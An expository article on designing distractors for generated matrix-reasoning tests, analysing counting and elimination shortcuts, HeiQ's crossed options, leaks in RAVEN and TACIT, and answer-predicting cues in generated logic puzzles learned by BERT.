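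Ideally, a distractor also shows which mistake the solver made. Ordinary scoring treats all wrong answers alike. In 1967, Louis Guttman and I. M. Schlesinger proposed building each distractor from a different combination of correct and incorrect steps, so that a wrong choice would indicate which steps the solver had mastered.

The following matrix, which has three rules and one figure per cell, can be used to compare the methods.

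| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | white circle, top | black square, top | grey triangle, top |
| Row 2 | black circle, centre | grey square, centre | white triangle, centre |
| Row 3 | grey circle, bottom | white square, bottom | ? |

The column determines the shape, the row determines the position, and every row has one white, one black and one grey figure. The missing cell therefore contains a black triangle at the bottom.

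### Copying and altering

The simplest way to get a plausible picture is to reuse one that is already there. Matzen and colleagues took this approach in the Sandia generator, which they wrote in 2010 to imitate Raven's standard test. Yang and colleagues list its six ways of making a distractor, all common in the original test. The program can

- copy a cell of the grid, such as the grey square at the centre;
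- change a cell at random, for instance by turning the grey circle at the bottom black;
- change the right answer at random, for instance by moving the black triangle to the top;
- change another distractor at random, for instance by turning that triangle into a square;
- combine features from different cells, such as a white circle at the centre;
- use features that occur nowhere in the grid, such as a striped star.

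In a trial, people found 840 generated items about as difficult as Raven's own. The comparison covers whole items, so it is only indirect evidence that the distractors work.

Random changes can easily produce the right answer. The example has three shapes, three shades and three positions, which makes 27 combinations. If a program picked each combination with equal probability, it would produce the black triangle at the bottom once in 27 attempts on average. About 23 percent of items with seven such distractors would contain a second copy of the right answer unless the program checked for it. Copying a cell carries the same risk in some matrices. When the shape depends on the sum of the row and column numbers, as in TACIT's harder matrices, the missing shape already occurs in two other cells.

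These distractors also reveal little about the solver. Only the shade of the black square at the top is correct, but the square came from two random changes rather than from a mistake people were expected to make. A researcher could still work out afterwards which rules each option obeys, but a random set may contain no option for a particular mistake, and people who make that mistake have to choose something else.

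### Modelling known errors

The matRiks package, a free generator by Epifania and colleagues, bases its wrong answers on the mistakes people make on Raven's tests. The manuals for those tests sort wrong choices into four classes, and Kunda and colleagues refined the scheme in 2016. A repetition error copies a cell next to the gap. A difference error is unlike anything in the matrix. A wrong-principle error follows a rule the matrix doesn't use. An incomplete correlate is the right answer except for one feature.

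For every matrix, matRiks builds up to ten distractors from these classes, and the test maker chooses which to use. The table shows how its recipes apply to the example item.

| Error class | How matRiks makes it | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Copy the cell to the left of the gap | White square, bottom |
| Repetition | Copy the cell above the gap | White triangle, centre |
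| Repetition | Copy the cell diagonally above the gap | Grey square, centre |
| Wrong principle | Copy a corner cell | Grey triangle, top |
| Wrong principle | Lay another cell over a corner cell | Grey triangle, top, with grey square, centre |
| Difference | Lay a new figure over a cell | Grey triangle, top, with a white star |
| Incomplete correlate | Invert the colour of the right answer | White triangle, bottom |
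| Incomplete correlate | Flip or rotate the right answer | Black triangle, bottom, pointing down |
| Incomplete correlate | Resize the right answer | Small black triangle, bottom |
| Incomplete correlate | Remove an element from the right answer | Impossible with a single figure |

A test maker can learn more from these distractors than from random ones, but the same distractor can belong to more than one class. For example, the cell above the gap has the right shape. Someone who chooses it may have copied a neighbouring cell without finding any rule, or may have found the shape rule and missed the other two.

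The recipes also don't guarantee that a solver needs every rule. In the table, the only options with a black figure are the right answer, the triangle pointing down and the small triangle. All the triangles in the grid point up and are the same size, so anyone can reject the last two without working out a rule. A solver can therefore find the right answer by working out only one of the three rules, the one that makes the missing figure black.

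This happens because matRiks always changes the same features (colour, orientation and size), whichever rules the matrix has. In one of Epifania and colleagues' examples, the rules govern shape, filling and orientation, but the package still produces a distractor that differs from the right answer only in size. To meet Wang and Su's necessity condition, the generator would have to change only features that have a rule.

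Epifania and colleagues had to define many exceptions, because some recipes fail for some matrices. If the only rule runs down the columns, all the cells in a row are alike, so copying the cell to the left of the gap gives the right answer. Some figures can't change colour, so recipes that change it fail. In these cases, matRiks issues a warning and prints the right answer with a thick black cross over it. Test makers need to leave these pictures out, since the answer is visible under the cross.

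A person also needs to check the "difference" distractor. In both of their multi-layer examples, Epifania and colleagues were dissatisfied with the first version and changed the random seed to get another.

### Changing one feature of the right answer

A generator can instead start from the right answer and break one rule at a time. Chierchia, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2019), in *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, call the result minimal-difference distractors. With the four options of a MaRs-IB item, a set for the example could be

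- a black triangle at the bottom (the right answer);
- a black square at the bottom;
- a white triangle at the bottom;
- a black triangle at the centre.

Now the solver needs all three rules. Anyone who misses the rule for position, for instance, has to guess between the two black triangles. Each distractor also corresponds to one missed rule. Wang and Su's generator makes its distractors this way, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for RAVEN, a matrix dataset they released for AI models in 2019.

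Medeiros extends the idea beyond matrices in TACIT, where every distractor breaks exactly one condition that the right answer meets. In the maze task, the four kinds of false path go through a wall, cross between layers without a portal, contain a gap or end at the wrong exit. Medeiros intends the distractors to help diagnose a model's errors. If a model often chose paths through walls but never paths with gaps, developers would know it was failing to check for walls.

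The method works less well in TACIT's matrix task, because the changed feature may not be governed by a rule. The figures vary in shape, colour, size, rotation and number, and each distractor changes the shape, colour, rotation or number. An easy puzzle has only one rule. If that rule governs shape, and every figure in the grid is single, blue and upright, the distractors might be a single blue upright figure of the wrong shape, a red figure, a rotated one and a pair. A solver who doesn't know the rule can discard the last three because nothing like them appears in the grid, and then has a 50 percent chance of guessing right.

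The weakness is worse if the only rule governs size. None of the distractors changes size, so none breaks the rule, and the solver never needs to use the rule. Symmetry is also a risk, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

### Why three rules need more than four options

Minimal-difference distractors require a solver who reasons from the rules to use all of them, but they also let the counting strategy succeed. In the set above, three of the four options are triangles, three are black and three are at the bottom, and only the right answer has all three features.

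Chierchia and colleagues therefore used a second type, paired-difference distractors, which have at least one feature in common with the right answer. One set that fits this description is

- a black triangle at the bottom (the right answer);
- a white triangle at the centre;
- a black square at the centre;
- a white square at the bottom.

Each shape, shade and position occurs twice, so counting features doesn't help. But the solver no longer needs all the rules, because only one option is a black triangle. Someone who has found the rules for shape and shade can ignore position. Chierchia and colleagues call this a "pop-out" effect, in which the right answer stands out to a solver who has reasoned about fewer features than the designer intended.

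The two types also give people who find only some of the rules different odds of guessing correctly. With the minimal-difference set, knowing one rule leaves three options and knowing two rules leaves two. With the paired-difference set, knowing one rule leaves two options and knowing two rules leaves only the right answer. This would help explain why Zorowitz and colleagues later found the minimal-difference versions harder.

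According to Chierchia and colleagues, once an item has three or more features to reason about, no set of four options can both make every rule necessary and prevent solvers from finding the answer by counting features. The shape rule is necessary only if one of the wrong options is right in everything except shape. Otherwise, a solver can identify the answer from shade and position alone. The rules for shade and position each require a similar distractor. These three distractors and the answer fill all four options, so the right shape, shade and position each appear in three of them, and a solver can find the answer by picking the most common value of each feature. Four rules would require four distractors, but there is only room for three.

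For a two-rule item, four options are enough. If the example had no rule for shade, the options could be a triangle at the bottom, a triangle at the top, a square at the bottom and a square at the top. Each shape and each position occurs twice, and the solver still needs both rules.

Chierchia and colleagues kept the four-option format and assigned one of the two distractor types to each item more or less at random. This limits the effect of either weakness on the whole test, but every complex item still has one of them.

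### Crossing right and wrong versions of every rule

The balanced two-rule set contains every combination of a right or wrong shape with a right or wrong position. HeiQ, the test by Pallentin and colleagues, does the same with three rules, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. In one item, an identity rule determines the outer shape, an addition rule the pattern inside it, and a progression the direction of an arrow.

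| Option | Outer shape | Inner pattern | Arrow | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right (hexagon) | wrong | right (up and left) | 2 |
| b | wrong (circle) | right | wrong (left) | 1 |
| c | right (hexagon) | wrong | wrong (left) | 1 |
| d | wrong (circle) | right | right (up and left) | 2 |
| e | wrong (circle) | wrong | right (up and left) | 1 |
| f | right (hexagon) | right | right (up and left) | 3 |
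| g | right (hexagon) | right | wrong (left) | 2 |
| h | wrong (circle) | wrong | wrong (left) | 0 |

Four options contain a hexagon and four a circle, and the patterns and arrows are balanced in the same way. Pairs of features are balanced too. For example, two of the hexagons have an arrow pointing left and two have one pointing up and left. A solver who has found the rule for the outer shape is left with options a, c, f and g, and the other features are still evenly split among these four. Counting features therefore doesn't help the solver choose an option, either at the start or after finding the first rule.

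The solver also needs all three rules. Someone who knows only two is left with two options and a 50 percent chance of guessing right, which Pallentin and colleagues accept as unavoidable in a multiple-choice test. If each rule has only one wrong version, no smaller set of options can make all three rules necessary and also balance the features exactly.

Wrong answers have to look credible, so Pallentin and colleagues keep them close to the right ones. In one practice item, a dot moves 90 degrees clockwise from cell to cell. In the wrong answers, it moves 180 degrees or goes counterclockwise. A person who has noticed that the dot moves, but not how, has no obvious reason to reject them.

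### What a choice reveals about the solver

In HeiQ's scoring by rule, a person who chooses option a gets credit for the outer shape and the arrow but not for the pattern. A single choice is weak evidence of which rules a person knows, because someone who knows only the rule for the outer shape and guesses among the four hexagons will get the pattern right half the time. But each rule occurs in 15 of the 48 items, which averages out much of this luck.

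Scoring the eight rules separately appears to help predict school grades. Among participants under 24, the total score explained 23 percent of the variance in grades, while the eight separate scores explained 27 percent after adjustment for the larger number of predictors. The improvement is modest and would be more convincing if it held in a new group of people.

Pallentin and colleagues also compared HeiQ with Raven's advanced test in 72 people who took both. School grades correlated at −0.49 with HeiQ and −0.38 with Raven's test (negative because lower numbers are better grades in Germany). They report a significant difference (one-sided p = 0.048), but a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The tests also differ in length and content, so the comparison is weak evidence that the crossed distractors made the difference.

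### How many options a two-rule item has

Published descriptions of HeiQ are inconsistent about how many distractors its two-rule items have. Pallentin and colleagues write that two-rule items have seven distractors and three-rule items have eight. But their three-rule example has seven, and their two-rule practice item has eight. Pallentin, Danner and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Short Parallel and Extra-Short Form*, also show a two-rule item with eight distractors. The two numbers in the original text were probably swapped.

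Nine options also fit a crossed design. In the practice item, each of the two rules has one right version and two wrong ones, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The dot can be in either of two wrong places, and the triangle from the addition rule can have the wrong size or the wrong orientation.

If all the two-rule items follow this pattern, some of the general claims about HeiQ hold only for three-rule items. According to the 2024 article, there is exactly one distractor for every combination of rules applied correctly and incorrectly. But two rules have only three such combinations besides the right answer, and a 3 × 3 design has eight distractors to divide among them. Two obey only the first rule, two obey only the second, and four obey neither, so the original article's claim that all but one distractor obey at least one rule would also be false for these items.

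The chance level also changes. A guess would be correct on 11 percent of two-rule items and 12.5 percent of three-rule items. When each rule is scored separately, a guess would earn credit for a rule a third of the time in two-rule items and half the time in three-rule items. Each rule occurs in six two-rule items and nine three-rule items, so a person who guessed throughout would score about 43 percent on every rule.

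### Crossing with one rule or four

Full crossing needs at least two rules, so HeiQ has no one-rule items. Blum and Holling's generator, IMak, can make one-rule items by adding a feature that has no rule. According to Yang and colleagues, it crosses four values of the feature that has a rule with two values of a feature that stays constant in the matrix. This makes eight options, but a solver can discard half of them without finding the rule, because they differ from the matrix in the constant feature.

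For two rules, IMak crosses three values of each feature and drops one of the nine combinations, which leaves the features slightly unbalanced. Three rules give eight options, as in HeiQ. Four rules would give 16, of which IMak discards half.

It matters which half of the options the generator discards. If it kept only those that break none, two or four of the rules, each right feature would occur in four of the eight options, so counting features would not reveal the answer. But no option would break exactly one rule, so anyone who knew three of the rules could find the answer without the fourth. Paired-difference distractors have the same weakness in items with three rules. Keeping the options that break only one rule would make all four rules necessary, but the right features would then be too common unless the test offered more options.

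### "None of these"

Some test makers add an option stating that no answer is correct. The 4×4 matrices that Preuß and Preckel used have this option alongside the right answer and seven distractors. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* describes generated matrices with six options, one of which is "none of the answer alternatives is correct". The MatrixDeveloper test in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* has 16 options, including "No option is correct".

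A "none of these" option is meant to discourage response elimination, in which a solver rejects all the pictures but one and concludes that the last must be right. Because the last remaining picture could also be wrong, the solver has to check it against the rules.

A "none of these" option works only if people believe it is sometimes the right answer. If it never is, people who take several tests may learn to ignore it, especially if they get feedback after every item, as participants did in the MatrixDeveloper study. A generator can easily make it correct in some items by replacing the right picture with another distractor.

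In those items, however, a solver can work out the wrong answer and still get the point. Suppose the options for the example include no black triangle at the bottom, and a solver wrongly concludes that the missing figure is a grey circle at the top. If that isn't among the options either, the solver will choose "none of these" and be marked correct. That choice also doesn't show which rules the solver understood, so the option undermines the diagnostic purpose of a crossed design.

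IMak adds a further option, "I don't know". Yang and colleagues suggest that the two extra options encourage people to work out the answer instead of eliminating pictures. Scores also include fewer lucky guesses when people who are stuck choose "I don't know". But if wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing gives a higher score on average, so the option lowers the scores of people who admit they are stuck.

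## When the answer options give the answer away

Someone who has never seen the question can sometimes work out the right answer from the options alone. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, argued that this is true of some common intelligence tests. They formulated three set-theoretic principles for deducing the answer from the options, applied them to two tests and reported an experiment that supported the idea. The counting strategy also uses only the options, and one can predict with simple arithmetic when it will succeed.

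### The arithmetic of counting

To count systematically, a solver compares each option with all the others and adds up the attribute values they have in common:

score of an option = Σ (number of other options with the same value), summed over all attributes

The solver then picks the option with the highest score. In the example below, the right answer is two upright blue triangles (option c), and each of the four distractors changes a different attribute.

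| Option | Shape | Colour | Rotation | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | pentagon | blue | upright | 2 | 9 |
| b | triangle | blue | quarter turn | 2 | 9 |
| c | triangle | blue | upright | 2 | 12 |
| d | triangle | red | upright | 2 | 9 |
| e | triangle | blue | upright | 3 | 9 |

The right answer shares three values with each of the four distractors, so its score is 4 × 3 = 12. Each distractor shares three values with the right answer but only two with each of the other three distractors, because no two distractors differ from the right answer in the same way. A distractor's score is therefore 3 + 3 × 2 = 9.

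More generally, when every distractor changes one attribute, the right answer outscores each distractor by the number of other distractors that change a different attribute. Here the lead is three points. If three distractors changed the shape and one changed the colour, the right answer would lead each shape distractor by one point and the colour distractor by three, so a test taker could still find it by counting.

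The correct answer's lead disappears only if all the distractors change the same attribute, each to a different value. Suppose each of the five options shows two upright blue shapes, which are triangles in one option and pentagons, squares, hexagons and stars in the others. Any two options have three values in common, so every option scores 12. But the options differ only in shape, so the solver needs only the rule for shape. That is ideal for an item with one rule, but it makes two of the rules redundant in an item with three.

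### TACIT's matrix task

The table matches Medeiros's description of the distractors in TACIT's matrix task, each of which changes the right answer's shape, colour, rotation or number. Every puzzle has four distractors, and the generator goes through the four types of change in a fixed order to cover them all, so each type should occur once. The fifth attribute, size, is the same in all five options and adds four points to every score. The right answer would therefore score 16 and each distractor 13. A solver could pick the right answer every time without seeing the matrix, compared with 20 percent of the time by guessing.

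Medeiros presents these near misses as a safeguard against superficial matching. Each distractor is hard to reject on its own because it looks almost exactly like the right answer, but comparing the options with one another can give the answer away.

This conclusion is deduced from the published description, and the released puzzles could differ from that description. For example, if the right answer is a square, its rotated copy looks identical, and counting ends in a tie between the two. Anyone with the dataset could test the deduction quickly, because each puzzle's accompanying file lists the types of change in its distractors. The benchmark was released without model scores, so we can't tell from it whether models use the shortcut. If they did, the difficulty tiers would mean little, since counting works equally well with one rule or three.

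Some of the puzzles would be simple to repair. For an easy puzzle whose only rule governs shape or colour, the generator could give each of the five options a different shape or colour and keep everything else the same, since it has six shapes and ten colours to choose from. This wouldn't work for rotation, number or size, which have only four, four and three possible values, too few for five options.

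Puzzles with two or more rules are harder to repair because they have five options. If every value of an attribute is to occur equally often among five options, the attribute must have either one value throughout or five different ones. An attribute with one value doesn't help the solver choose, so the answer would have to depend on an attribute with five values, which identifies it by itself. One rule would then always be enough. For two rules, a designer could come close to balance by combining a right and a wrong value for each rule in all four possible ways, then adding a fifth option with a different wrong value for each. A solver who counted how often each value occurs could eliminate the fifth option but would have to guess among the other four, so the chance of success would rise only from 20 to 25 percent.

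The same description implies a different leak in two of TACIT's other tasks. One asks whether two networks have the same structure, and the other asks whether a tangled loop is unknotted. Both are yes/no questions, which the solver answers by choosing a picture of a green or red badge. Medeiros lists only one type of distractor for them, the opposite answer, but says that every puzzle has four distractors. If the right answer is green, all four distractors should be red, and the solver can choose the odd one out. These two tasks make up 1,200 of the 6,000 puzzles. The counting strategy would fail on all of them because the right answer is the rarest, but a model trained on such items could easily learn to choose the odd one out.

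The answer options in the maze task may also give the answer away. Each distractor is a copy of the right path with one fault. If the faults are in different places, every part of the right path appears in at least four of the five pictures, so a solver could reconstruct the path by majority vote.

### Why crossed options resist counting

In a three-rule item from HeiQ, each version of the outer shape, inner pattern and arrow occurs in four of the eight options. Each option therefore shares its shape with three others, its pattern with three and its arrow with three. Every option has 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 matches, so a solver can't find the answer by counting them.

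Full crossing needs many options, because each extra rule doubles the number of combinations, to 16 for four rules and 32 for five. With four rules, the eight combinations that break none, two or four of them are enough to make counting useless, even after the solver has found one rule. But a solver who knows any three of the rules can then ignore the fourth. A set of ten options would make every rule necessary and still show the right version of each feature in exactly half of the options. It would consist of the right answer, four options that each break one rule, four that each obey only one, and one that breaks all four. But a solver who finds one rule is left with five options, and the right version of every other feature occurs in three of them, so counting works again. Preventing this while keeping every rule necessary takes all 16 combinations.

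The distractors also become less plausible on average. When every distractor breaks just one of three rules, each still follows the other two, whereas HeiQ's seven distractors follow an average of only 1.3.

Even a crossed set of options can give the answer away if the solver counts different features from those the designer balanced. HeiQ's two-rule practice item has nine options, which combine three dot positions with three versions of a triangle. Pallentin and colleagues write that the wrong triangles vary in either size or orientation. If each wrong triangle changes only one of these, six of the nine options have the right size and six have the right orientation, but only three have both. A solver can therefore find the right triangle without looking at the matrix, by picking the most common size and the most common orientation. The solver must still guess the dot's position, so the chance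 of success rises from 11 to 33 percent. Designers should count how often each value occurs for every property a solver might notice, including properties that vary within a single rule.

### How many items in human tests leak

Test takers can solve a large share of the items in several established tests by counting. Pallentin and colleagues cite earlier analyses that put the share at about 50 percent for Raven's advanced test, 35 percent for the advanced Bochum Matrices Test, 60 percent for a German test of intellectual giftedness, 70 percent for the Naglieri Nonverbal Ability Test and 75 percent for the Wiener Matrizen-Test. The Bochum test has the lowest figure, but even though its designers followed explicit construction rules, about a third of its items can still be solved this way.

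The percentages include only the items for which counting singles out the correct option. Counting can also narrow the choice on other items. In the giftedness test, it raises the chance of guessing correctly to 50 percent on a further 15 percent of the items. Someone who only counted would thus solve about two thirds of that test before any lucky guesses on the rest. On Raven's advanced test, which has 36 items with eight options each, they would solve about 18 by counting, while someone who guessed throughout would solve 4.5 on average.

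These figures show how well counting can work, but people may rely on it far less. HeiQ was designed to make counting useless. Among 76 people who took both HeiQ and Raven's advanced test, scores correlated at 0.81, or 0.90 after correcting for measurement error. If many people had relied on counting in Raven's test, the two tests would probably have ranked them more differently. The sample is small, but the result suggests that few people count systematically when nobody has taught them to. Coached test takers might, and so might neural networks, which can learn from thousands of examples that the most typical option tends to be right.

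### Networks that saw only the options

Barrett and colleagues anticipated this problem when they built the Procedurally Generated Matrices in 2018. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the eight options without the matrix. It chose the right option 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. With 200,000 test items, luck can't explain the difference. A person who knew the answer to 11 percent of the items and guessed the rest would score about the same.

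Among the networks that saw the whole item, the best scored 62.6 percent, so most of its success must have come from the matrix. The weakest, a simpler image network, scored 33.0 percent, and much of that could have come from the answer options.

Barrett and colleagues did not identify the cue, but it may have been how crowded the pictures were. On items with a single rule, the options-only network scored 30.1 percent when the rule was OR and 17.2 percent when it was AND. OR keeps everything from two cells, so the right answer tends to be crowded, while AND keeps only what they share. A network that tended to pick crowded pictures would therefore score higher on OR items. The number of rules hardly affected the options-only score, which stayed between 21 and 24 percent for items with one to four rules. When the best network saw the whole item, its accuracy fell from 68.5 percent with one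 rule to 44.5 percent with three.

Whatever the cue was, it mostly stopped working when the test items differed systematically from the training items, using unfamiliar attribute values or combinations of rules. The options-only network scored between 11.6 and 18.4 percent on these tests. On new pairs of familiar rules, it scored 15.0 percent, while the best network that was also given the matrix scored 41.9 percent. The options therefore can't account for that network's ability to combine rules in new ways.

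When training also required the options-only network to predict the matrix's rules, its score on ordinary test items fell from 22.4 to 13.5 percent, although the options were the same. A researcher who had tried only this version would have concluded that the options gave almost nothing away.

The RAVEN dataset had a much larger leak. Every distractor differs from the right answer in a single attribute, as in TACIT's matrix task. In 2021, Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues reported that this lets networks pick the right answer without seeing the matrix. According to Yang and colleagues, who review both papers, networks trained only on RAVEN's options reached accuracies from just over 70 percent to more than 90 percent, higher than the same networks trained on complete items.

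Yang and colleagues explain the flaw with a diagram in which each option is a point and a line joins any two options that differ in one attribute. In RAVEN, the right answer is the centre of a star, with a line to every distractor. Both groups kept the matrices and replaced the options. In Hu and colleagues' Impartial-RAVEN, each option has exactly three lines, so none stands out. The eight options of a three-rule HeiQ item also have exactly three lines each.

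The generator for RAVEN-FAIR, Benny and colleagues' version, starts with only the right answer. It repeatedly picks an existing option at random, changes one attribute and adds the result to the set. Later distractors may therefore be variations of earlier ones, and the right answer is no longer always the option most similar to the others. Two networks trained on the new options alone had accuracy below 20 percent on both repaired versions.

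Yang and colleagues expect that a solver who sees enough RAVEN-FAIR items could still gain an advantage. For example, in a set of three options, the first distractor is made by changing the right answer, and the second by changing either of those two with equal probability. If the two changes affect different attributes, one option lies between the other two, a single change from each. This middle option is equally likely to be the right answer or the first distractor, and it is never the second. Choosing it therefore succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random guess.

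### What elimination does to a test's validity

Counting is an extreme case of response elimination, but most of the evidence on validity concerns elimination in general. *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices* (Arendasy and Sommer, 2013) reports a study of 418 people who solved generated matrices. Their scores reflected fluid intelligence less well when they used elimination, and they resorted to it when an item demanded more mental control than they could manage. In a second study with 1,890 people, redesigning the options to prevent elimination made the test a better measure of reasoning. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes broad evidence that scores are more closely tied to general intelligence when people construct the answer.

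A fallback strategy such as elimination weakens a test because it helps weaker reasoners most. Suppose one person can solve 80 percent of the items by reasoning and another 40 percent. If each then solves half of their remaining items by elimination, their scores rise to 90 and 70 percent, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If people also differ in how readily they use elimination, part of the remaining gap reflects that difference.

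Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) made the most direct comparison of answer formats in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*. They randomly assigned 151 students to three versions of a test with the same 38 stems. The first group had no options and built the missing cell from a set of symbols. The second group's wrong options broke the rules, for instance by omitting one or applying it in the wrong direction. The third group's wrong options recombined the visual parts of the right answer. Both multiple-choice versions had nine options, including "all wrong".

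In the item that Becker and colleagues print as an example, the right answer is a half circle with two squares. The rule-breaking distractors seem to change only the half circle or only the squares. If so, the right half circle appears in five of the eight pictures and the right squares in four, and a test taker can find the answer by counting, because it is the only option that has both. The recombined set instead combines each of four orientations of the half circle with the presence or absence of the squares. Each picture has the same orientation as one other and matches three others in having or lacking the squares, so all eight score 4.

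| Answer format | Average share solved | Correlation with general intelligence | Correlation with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the answer | 44% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Rule-breaking options | 54% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Recombined options | 58% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The stems were identical, so the answer options alone reduced the correlation with general intelligence from 0.61 to 0.12 in one multiple-choice version and hardly reduced it in the other. Guessing can't explain the difference, because both versions had the same number of options. Using distractors that were all wrong was not enough to protect the rule-breaking version from this drop.

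The correlations are very uncertain because only 96 of the students took the intelligence test, or about 32 per group if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.24 to 0.45. The difference between 0.12 and 0.61 would pass a two-sided significance test, but the difference between 0.12 and 0.53 would not.

The answer format also affected how well the number of rules predicted difficulty. The table shows the average share of people who solved the items.

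| Rules | Number of items | Building the answer | Rule-breaking options | Recombined options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 15 | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 10 | 41% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 5 | 24% | 38% | 52% |
| 5 | 2 | 22% | 37% | 57% |

Items with five rules were far harder than items with two when people had to build the answer, but equally hard when people chose from the recombined options. Lucky guesses account for only a small part of this change. If 22 percent of people can work out the answer to a five-rule item and the rest pick one of nine options at random, about 31 percent should get it right, but 57 percent did.

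Becker and colleagues suspect that good distractors are harder to make when an item has many rules. A picture with many parts has too many possible combinations to show, so the designer must omit most of them, and those that remain contain information about the answer. The number of options also limits how many rules can matter, because eight pictures can show every combination of only three two-valued features. If the options in a five-rule item vary in only three features, the solver can ignore the other two rules, and the item is no harder than a three-rule item. This would explain why the results for three, four and five rules are so similar in the recombined version, although seven items with four or five rules are too few to establish the pattern.

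## When sampling and drawing choices predict the answer

Some shortcuts remain even without answer options. A generator makes many random choices before it computes the answer, and some of them make one answer more likely than another. A model that trains on enough items can learn this connection and use it instead of reasoning.

Sampling choices can predict the answer even when the program has no mistakes. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained models on arithmetic problems in which only the remainder after division by 38 counts. If one of the numbers was 0, 2 or 19, the answer was very likely to be 0, so a solver could guess it without working out the intermediate step. The trained models relied more on skipping that step in these problems than in others.

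### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied such cues in generated logic puzzles. (They are a different group from the makers of RAVEN.) The puzzles are text, but the same problem arises in pictures. Each puzzle lists some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then rules and a query. Unlike the rules of a matrix, these rules are stated outright. Here is a small example:

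- Fact: Alice is happy.
- Rules: If happy, then kind. If kind and tall, then rich.
- Query: Is Alice rich?

The first rule proves that Alice is kind. Nothing proves that she is tall, so the second rule doesn't apply and the answer is "false". Here, "false" means only that the query can't be proved.

Adding the rule "If happy, then tall" would change the answer to "true". An extra rule can never change "true" to "false", because a proof remains valid whatever else the puzzle contains. Logicians call this monotonicity. The answer is therefore more likely to be "true" in puzzles with more rules, unless the designer prevents it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80.

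Extra facts have the same effect as extra rules. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

A designer can't easily avoid the problem by leaving the number of rules to chance. Puzzles in this study have 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four rules per adjective. If every possible puzzle were equally likely, over 99.99 percent would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to build a large puzzle. To get puzzles of all sizes, the generator has to choose the number of rules first, and that number, an obvious difficulty parameter, also predicts the answer.

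### The same puzzles from a different generator

Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators that can each produce any puzzle within these limits. The rules-first generator draws facts, rules and a query at random, then works out the answer. The answers-first generator first marks each adjective true or false, then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks.

They trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on hundreds of thousands of puzzles from each generator. The table gives its accuracy by the number of reasoning steps. The last row is for a modified answers-first generator whose puzzles tend to have more alternative proofs.

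| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Modified answers-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

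A model that had learned to apply the rules would do about equally well on puzzles from any generator. BERT did well only on puzzles that needed few steps or came from a generator it had trained on, although it was large enough to apply the rules. When Zhang and colleagues set a BERT model's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of the proof, it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

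To test whether BERT was using the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers made a balanced set of rules-first puzzles in which that number no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On six-step puzzles, the model trained on the original set scored 95.5 percent on original puzzles but 88.3 percent on balanced ones, so it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set also did better on six-step puzzles from the answers-first generator, scoring 68.1 percent compared with 57.3 percent for the model trained on the original set.

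However, most of the failure remained, so the number of rules explains only part of it. The rest could come from other cues or from a lack of practice with puzzles built differently.

### The cost of removing a cue

Zhang and colleagues balanced their data by discarding puzzles. They had 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, of which only about 170 had the answer "false". Keeping an equal number of "true" puzzles left 339. To avoid ending up with hardly any large puzzles, they had to generate many more candidates than they needed. If *q* is the share of the rarer answer, the number of candidates per puzzle kept is at least

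k = 1 / (2q)

With 80 rules, *q* is 0.073 and *k* is about 6.8. Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million puzzles for the whole set and kept a tenth of them.

Combining cues makes the answer more predictable and *q* smaller. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent have the answer "true", and balancing them takes about 5.5 candidates per puzzle. If the rules and facts also have an average length between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5 percent and balancing takes 20 candidates per puzzle. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1 percent and balancing takes 55.6 candidates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible, especially because nobody can list them all.

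The conclusion holds for this method, in which the designer discards puzzles until the answers balance. Removing every predictive feature is also impossible for a more basic reason, because the full text of a puzzle determines its answer. A realistic aim is to remove the cues that are easier to use than the reasoning, and there are ways to do that besides discarding puzzles.

### Later attempts

One alternative is to ask several questions about the same facts and rules. In *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), each set of facts and rules in the training data comes with similar numbers of true, false and unknown statements. The number of rules is then almost no help in predicting the answer, since it is the same for every statement in the set. This balancing doesn't control features of the statement itself, such as how often its words occur in the rules.

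In puzzles from Zhang and colleagues' rules-first generator, the number of rules whose conclusion is the queried adjective can predict the answer better than the total number of rules. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found that the number of such rules had a correlation of 0.49 with the answer, compared with 0.28 for the total.

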